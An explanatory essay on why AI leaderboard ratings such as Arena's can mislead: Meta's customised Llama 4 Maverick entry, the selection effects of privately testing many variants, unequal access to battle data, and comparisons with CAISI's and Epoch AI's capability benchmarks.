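In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model anyone could download, and advertised an Arena score of 1417. That put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). An open model seemed to have almost caught up with the best closed ones.

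That score was for a variant that Meta had given Arena, not the version people could download. Meta's small print described the variant as "optimized for conversationality". Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes its answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. With style control, the variant fell from second place to fifth. Arena then rated the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. The Decoder adds that neighbouring models often had very close scores, so the drop of 30 places may be less dramatic than it sounds.

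In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the rated variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its rules. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

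The Verge notes that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules. Meta's launch text credited the score to "an experimental chat version", but in a sentence praising Maverick's value for money, where a reader could easily have missed the distinction. Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the score was worthless to him because he couldn't use the model that received it.

### Reasoning settings, hosts and system prompts

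Most differences between the rated model and the one a customer uses are smaller than Maverick's, and Arena now puts many of them in the model's name. It rates Claude Opus 5 at the High and Max reasoning settings as two models. Its coding board lists GPT-5.6 Sol both on its own and with Codex, OpenAI's coding software. Arena also listed versions of ByteDance's image model Seedream 4 separately because another company hosted some of them. A headline that omits these labels can make a claim about a setting that nobody has rated.

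Models with the same name can have different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rules dated 30 April 2026, let a model's maker choose its system prompt. A prompt for a warm tone might win votes, but a customer using the model without that prompt would get different answers. The October 2026 rules omit the sentence about system prompts and neither allow nor forbid the practice.

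### Why the best of several scores is too high

Even when the rated model is the released one, its score can be too high if the company picked the highest of several scores. Suppose a company submits two identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1500. Each copy's measured rating is equally likely to be 1490 or 1510, and the company publishes only the higher one. It publishes 1510 unless both copies come out at 1490, which happens one time in four. The average published score is therefore 1505, five points too high.

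Real measurement errors roughly follow a bell curve, so the best score keeps rising as the company tests more copies. The expected excess is

excess = e(N) × h / 1.96

where h is the half-width of each copy's 95% confidence interval and e(N) is the average highest value among N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50.

| Identical copies tested | Excess with intervals of ±5 | Excess with intervals of ±10 | Excess with intervals of ±20 |
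|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 19.1 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 11.5 | 22.9 |

Doubling the width of the interval doubles the excess. Testing 50 copies instead of 10 raises it by less than half. With 20 copies, the excess is about as large as the published margin of error.

Choosing the highest-scoring variant can create a false tie. Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model, each rated with an interval of ±10 points, and keeps the one with the highest score. If that copy ties with a rival that submitted only one model, the company's model is on average about 8 points behind. This selection effect alone uses up most of a 10-point equivalence margin.

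### Private testing before release

Companies tested many variants in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which Stanford HAI cites in its caveats, combined records of 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. Eight of the 13 researchers worked at Cohere, a company that submits its own models to Arena.

Arena's public data leave out private variants. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who they were. Arena discards votes from battles that include this question. The researchers traced 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had 16 more on the image leaderboard. Models sometimes give the wrong developer, so the counts are approximate. None of the private models came from an academic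 laboratory.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that its testing policy was secret. The rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any company could submit as many variants as LMArena had room for. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Cohere began private testing only after LMArena told Cohere's staff, in talks that started in November 2024, that other companies were doing it. The nine tests therefore don't show that smaller developers generally knew about the option. Neither side disputes that companies could see the private scores and that LMArena published scores only for models that became public.

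How much a company gains this way is more disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its list of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in its description of the simulation. LMArena objected that the original simulation drew random scores with an arbitrarily chosen spread, which determined the result. LMArena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

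Much of this disagreement disappears when luck is separated from real differences between variants. Singh and colleagues calculate an excess of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. Their approximate formula overestimates this excess, and the exact expected value is about 14 points. If 35% of the battles end in ties, which makes the scores less noisy, the excess falls to about 11.5 points, almost the same as LMArena's figure.

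Variants that differ from each other produce a larger gain. If s is the standard deviation of their true ratings and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error, the best of N scores exceeds the average variant's rating by about

e(N) × √(s² + σ²)

and a share s²/(s² + σ²) of this is a real difference in what voters prefer. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a combined spread of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, σ is about 6 points, so some 47 of the 50 points would be real and only 3 would be luck.

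New votes reduce only the part of the gain that came from luck. If the votes from before the release stay in the fit, an 11-point excess based on 3,000 votes shrinks to 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1 point after 27,000. The 47 points would remain, because voters do prefer that variant. LMArena considers such gains legitimate because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

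That defence works for preference parity, because if the company releases the variant it picked, customers get a model that Arena's voters like more. The defence is weaker for capability parity, because the variant voters like best may be the one with the most appealing style. A company that tests 20 variants can then match the rating of a rival that tested one, even if the rival's models are generally better. Singh and colleagues simulated a case in which a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one this way.

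*The Leaderboard Illusion* also reports an experiment with private testing on the live site. In March 2025 its researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena answered that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores are not evidence of a real difference. That is correct, since the gap is 17 ±30 points. But a company that can publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from chance differences too. With intervals this wide, publishing the higher score of two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

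Two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Cohere had considered both strong candidates for release. The gap of 38 ±34 points is probably at least partly real, but a single pair can't show how much other companies' variants differ. Only Arena and the companies have those scores, so the size of the total gain remains in dispute.

### Who gets the data

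A company can also tailor a model to Arena's voters if it has enough of their prompts. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data, OpenAI's 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models combined 29.7%.

LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the battles, and that an earlier figure of 8.8% had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. Singh and colleagues report similar figures under the same definitions, with 8.9% for fully open-source models and 38.6% when open-weight models are included.

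The researchers and LMArena disagree more about whether the division of battles is fair. In the researchers' sample, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 battles on one day in February 2025, while no model from the start-up Reka exceeded 3.3% on any day. LMArena said it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. New models also get extra battles so that their scores settle quickly. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published in May, a model had five times the normal sampling weight until it reached 3,000 votes. GPT-4.5 had come out the day before that count, so it probably got some of its large share because it was new.

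To measure the effect of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also evaluated each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Training examples from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Equivalent rating gap | MMLU score |
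|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 205 points behind | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 51 points behind | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | Level | 65.9% |

With more Arena data, the model went from losing three in four battles against Llama to apparent parity with it, while its knowledge score stayed about the same or fell slightly. The researchers describe the rise in win rate as a 112% gain.

LMArena objected that no people voted in this test, so it doesn't show anything about scores on the live site. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation was measured across models in general and may be weaker for a model trained on data similar to the test. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data can raise judged preference without raising knowledge, but it doesn't measure how many points a company would gain from human voters.

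Arena's prompts are also partly predictable. Of the prompts Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. Arena limits the most common duplicates when it calculates ratings, so having seen a prompt before helps less than this figure suggests.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in Arena battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on older prompts, which makes a tie with a current model harder to interpret. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

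### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, as they appeared online in October 2026, address the Maverick problem. The leaderboard lists only models that are publicly available worldwide, and companies must keep them accessible for at least 30 days. A company can have a model listed up to two weeks before its full release if it publicly commits to the release and confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

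The rules do less to limit how companies choose a variant. Companies may still test several variants anonymously, see the scores privately and withdraw a variant before its test is finished. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests. But once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the company can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

If a company tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. LMArena originally planned to use such a label only when more than ten variants had been in testing at once, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current label, introduced in September 2025, applies regardless of how many variants the company tested, but Arena no longer specifies in its rules how many new votes are enough.

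Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a company could test at once, such as to three. The October 2026 rules contain neither measure. Outsiders can also try to manipulate ratings by working out which model wrote an answer and voting for that model. Arena tries to prevent this with bot checks and limits on votes.

A reader can therefore see that a score is preliminary, but not whether the model was the only candidate or the best of 27. For a model with tens of thousands of votes since its release, any luck in the original choice has mostly averaged out. For a new model with 4,000 votes, that luck may still add several points to the score, enough to turn a narrow deficit into a tie.

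## Ratings compared with tests of capability

Unequal models can tie because of a lucky choice of variant, an easy mix of prompts or voters' taste for a certain style, and the votes alone don't show which ties have these causes. One check is to give the same models tasks whose results a computer or an expert can mark right or wrong.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released it in April 2026. CAISI ran V4 Pro and three American models on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's overall score in the last row.

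| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
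| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | 63 | 46 | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
| Overall score | | 1260 ±28 | 999 ±27 | 800 ±28 | 749 ±46 |

CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 difficult hacking challenges. CAISI gave V4 Pro only some of them and estimated its score on the full set. PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 result because of a technical problem.

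The overall scores come from item response theory, a method developed for exams. Counting correct answers is unfair to a student who sat harder questions, so the method estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the whole record of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. For a model of ability θ and a task of difficulty δ, the simplest version of the theory, which CAISI uses, is

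P(model solves task) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a task in place of the second model. The model wins if it solves the task and loses if it fails. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI reports abilities on an Elo scale, so 200 extra points multiply the odds of solving a given task by about three, and 400 points multiply them by ten.

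GPT-5.5's 261-point lead over Opus 4.6 means its odds of solving a task are about 4.5 times as high. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 82% of the time and V4 Pro 24%.

Most benchmarks include tasks that are easy or hard for both models, which narrows the gap between their percentage scores. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks: one at a model's own level, one 400 points easier and one 400 points harder. The model's chances of success are 50%, 91% and 9%, an average of 50%. A model rated 200 points higher has chances of 76%, 97% and 24%, an average of 66%. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by a similar margin, 14 to 17 percentage points, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

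V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. CAISI estimates the lag behind the American frontier at about eight months.

An ability score is still one number per model. If all models attempt the same tasks and every task has the same weight, the score in this version of the theory depends only on how many tasks a model solves, not which ones. Hazel and Holly, the invented models with equal averages and opposite strengths, would get the same score. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 199 points overall but beat it on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three mathematics competitions.

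CAISI also makes its own parity claim, calling the scores of V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini similar and using the pair to compare costs. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini. The gap in ability is 51 ±54 points if the errors are independent, which is a statistical tie. But the 90% interval runs from about 6 to 96, so the two models would pass an equivalence test only with a margin of nearly 100 points. At that margin, one model's odds could be 1.7 times the other's.

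### Why the two scales don't line up

Opus 4.6 has 999 points from CAISI and 1503 from Arena, but these scores can't be compared because each operator chose its own zero point. Gaps between models can't be compared between the two scales either, because an Arena gap gives the odds that voters prefer one model's answer to another's, while a CAISI gap compares two models' odds of solving the same task.

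The formula for voters who sometimes miss the right answer gives a rough conversion. This conversion assumes that GPT-5.5's 261-point lead in ability holds on every kind of task, and that voters split evenly unless exactly one answer is right. The last column uses 74%, the rate at which Arena's voters picked the right answer to mathematics prompts when only one answer was right.

| Opus 4.6 solves | GPT-5.5 solves | GPT-5.5's Arena lead if voters always spot the only right answer | Lead if they spot it 74% of the time |
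|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.8% | 3 | 1 |
| 91% | 98% | 24 | 12 |
| 50% | 82% | 114 | 53 |
| 9% | 31% | 77 | 37 |

On prompts that both models nearly always get right, a very large gap in ability becomes a lead of a few points on Arena.

### The same models on Arena

Arena added Opus 4.6 to its text board in February 2026, GPT-5.4 mini in March, and V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in April. It rated the two GPT models at the High reasoning setting, but CAISI tested them at xHigh, so Arena's ratings and CAISI's results aren't exactly comparable. GPT-5.5 entered the text board in seventh place.

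By 22 November, Opus 4.6 was eighth with 1503 points, and no version of GPT-5.5 was in the top ten, where the lowest score was 1501. IT之家 also lists the Chinese models down to 30th place, at 1482 points, and V4 Pro isn't among them. The table compares the minimum gaps implied by these positions with CAISI's scores and Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Pair | CAISI ability score | Epoch Capabilities Index | Arena text board, 22 November |
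|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 ahead by 261 ±39 | GPT-5.5 ahead by 3.1 | Opus 4.6 ahead by at least 2 |
| Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 ahead by 199 ±39 | Opus 4.6 ahead by 5.8 | Opus 4.6 ahead by at least 21 |

All three measures put Opus 4.6 above V4 Pro. CAISI found GPT-5.5 far stronger than Opus 4.6, but Arena's voters like it slightly less. The reasoning setting may explain part of this difference. Voters' taste probably explains more, since Arena found in its own fact-checking that people generally prefer Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's newest models are generally more factual.

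Kimi K3 shows how large the difference can be on hard tasks. It was 15 points behind Opus 4.6 on the November text board. In July, UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The most capable American models gained full control of the program, the most severe outcome, in 20 of the 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Allowing for chance, that result puts its true success rate below about 9%. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven.

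Those American models weren't necessarily the leaders on Arena, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards to measure their full capability. A customer using the public versions would get refusals on such tasks.

### Did the choice of benchmarks decide the result?

In DeepSeek's own report, by contrast, V4 Pro is about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, on benchmarks that DeepSeek chose. A sceptic could argue that CAISI, an agency of the US government, chose benchmarks that favour American models.

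CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmark suite before seeing V4 Pro's results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

Choosing the benchmarks beforehand doesn't make the suite neutral, though. Each domain has equal weight however many benchmarks it contains, so among the nine, one set of hacking challenges counts as much as three mathematics competitions combined. Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine percentages, and by 7.7 points when the domains are weighted equally.

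The comparison between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 depends almost entirely on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and DeepSeek didn't report results for any of them. On the other six benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 87.8% and Opus 4.6 averages 87.2%.

DeepSeek may have tuned V4 Pro towards well-known public tests, which would raise its scores there but not on PortBench or the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, because CAISI used non-public versions of both. Or V4 Pro may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles. In either case, the six familiar benchmarks don't support a claim of general parity. They also don't separate strong models well, since all four models score between 90% and 100% on the mathematics competitions.

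A similar pattern appeared in an earlier evaluation of another Chinese model with different hacking tests, which makes it less likely that the new benchmarks created the gap. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks, only four of which reappeared in May. Kimi K2 Thinking nearly equalled GPT-5 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (89.3% to 89.8%) but trailed it on the hacking benchmark Cybench (40.0% to 73.5%).

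Epoch AI gathers its benchmark results separately from CAISI, so its index is a further check. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. V4 Pro scores 149.7, which also places it level with GPT-5. V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 8.9 points, or about seven and a half months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since reasoning models appeared.

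GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 is larger than Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, but only about half as large on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also warns that makers of open-weight models may tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, in which case its index would understate how far they trail closed models.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and its successors

On Arena's text board, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same score and pass an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. Epoch AI hasn't scored Fable 5.2, but it has scored the earlier Fable 5, which is also level with Opus 4.6 on Arena.

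| Model | Release in 2026 | Arena text score, 22 November | Epoch Capabilities Index (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 1503 ±3 | 155.6 (152.3 to 163.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 1501 ±4 | 156.3 (153.5 to 163.9) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 1504 ±4 | 161.0 (158.2 to 169.2) |

Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 are tied on Arena, with more than 45,000 votes for each model and a 90% interval of −3 to 5 points for the gap between them. They were also nearly tied on an earlier version of Arena's board, at 1505 and 1506. On Epoch AI's index, however, Fable 5 leads by 5.4 points, which is nearly five months of progress at 14 points a year.

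The index alone isn't enough to tell whether the two models are equally capable, because their intervals overlap. If the errors are independent, the gap could be anywhere from about −3 to 14 points.

Opus 4.6 also trails the Fable line in other votes. On the front-end development board for 22 November, Fable 5.2 scored 1824 and tenth place scored 1743. Opus 4.6 joined that board in February but wasn't in the top ten, so Fable 5.2 was at least 81 points ahead and should win at least 61% of web page battles between the two.

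### A leaderboard without pairwise votes

Arena's agent board, which opened in June 2026, ranks models by how well they do whole tasks that people give them in Agent Mode, such as writing a program, summarizing research or making slides. Arena randomly assigns one model to each session, so the user never compares two answers. Random assignment also prevents users from giving the best models the hardest tasks, which could make those models look worse than they are.

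Arena launched the board with five signals:

- Confirmed success is whether the user finally marks the task as approved or disapproved.
- Praise versus complaint compares how often the user praises the work and complains about it.
- Steerability is whether the model fixes a mistake after the user corrects it.
- Bash recovery is how quickly the model gets past an error in the command line.
- Tool hallucination is whether the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist.

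Arena calculates a model's net improvement by subtracting the average result across all models from the model's own result on each signal, then averaging these differences over the signals. Suppose that three models succeed in 70%, 50% and 45% of tasks. Their average is 55%, so their improvements on this signal are +15, −5 and −10 points. If a fourth model with a 35% success rate is added, the average falls to 50% and the first three each gain five points, although their success rates haven't changed. The differences between those three stay the same.

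Because of this effect, Arena fixed the scores to a set of established models on 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). It also reduced the number of signals to four by dropping tool hallucination, since leading models now rarely make that mistake.

In the week to 22 November, Fable 5.2 led the agent board with a net improvement of 27.4% ±3.0, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 19.1%. On the text board the same week, Opus 5.5 was three points ahead of Fable 5.2, well within the margin of error. Fable 5.2 therefore did clearly better on longer jobs, even though voters couldn't separate the two models in chat. However, Arena used the Max setting for Opus 5.5 on the agent board and the High setting on the text board.

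Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which draws on more than a million agent sessions, shows similar differences. Fable 5.2 has 1487 points, 107 more than Opus 5.5, and Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on text, is seventh with 1291. Opus 4.6 isn't in the top 15, where the lowest score is 1229, so any score it has is at least 258 points below Fable 5.2's.

Fable 5.2 leads overall but not on task completion (formerly called confirmed success), where Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 1346, Fable 5.2 scores 1338 and Opus 5.5 scores 1334. Most of Fable 5.2's overall advantage must therefore come from praise, steerability and command-line reliability. Its median cost is $33.11 per task and its median time is an hour, compared with $8.60 and 26 minutes for Opus 5.5. A company that only needs the task finished might reasonably treat Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as equals and buy the cheaper one.

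The signals are not a strict test of correctness either, because a user can approve a program with a hidden bug, just as a voter can prefer a wrong answer. Random assignment makes the users of different models comparable at the start of a session, but it can't ensure that they are equally likely to click a button at the end. Scores also depend on how Arena defines the signals. In September it changed how it measures steerability, and in October it changed how it measures command-line errors. It reported that many models' scores shifted after the October change.

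Models that are close on the agent board are sometimes also close on the benchmarks. On 13 August, Arena (2026) listed net improvements of 9.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.9% for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI scores them at 158.3 and 158.6, respectively.

### High correlations and close pairs

Defenders of preference leaderboards can point out that models with high ratings also tend to do well on benchmarks. A small comparison supports this. On 14 May 2026, Arena (2026) listed the models with the best scores for their price on the coding prompts of its text board. The table compares seven of these models' Arena scores with their scores on Epoch AI's index.

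| Model | Arena, coding prompts | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1563 | 156.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1527 | 156.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1527 | 150.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1519 | 151.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1509 | 150.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1500 | 149.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1390 | 140.6 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.85, where 1 means identical order. Without gpt-oss-120b, by far the weakest model, it is 0.75. Among the four models in the middle, from GPT-5.4 to Gemini 3 Flash, it is 0.11.

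Seven models are too few for a reliable estimate, and several have index scores too close to rank with confidence. But in the table, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, have the same Arena score on coding prompts. GPT-5.4 leads by 5.5 points on the index, about the same as the gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

Benchmarks don't agree perfectly with each other either. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for those in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. Epoch AI's index excludes Elo-style boards because it needs scores between 0 and 1. Arena ratings that correlated at about 0.7 with a given benchmark would predict its results about as well as another benchmark typically does.

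Epoch AI cautions that such correlations depend on the range of models included. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test will rank models so far apart in the same order, which raises the correlation. When models were released within a few months of each other, different tests can rank them differently.

The effect is large enough to matter on Arena's board. Suppose ratings and ability correlate at 0.95 across all models, and ratings have a standard deviation of 120 points. The top 22 models on 22 November lay within 39 points of each other. If their ratings are spread evenly over that range, the correlation between rating and ability among them would be only about 0.27. With an overall correlation of 0.98, it would still be only 0.42.

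With a correlation of 0.95, a model rated 200 points above another would almost certainly be more capable, while a model rated 10 points higher would be more capable about 57% of the time.
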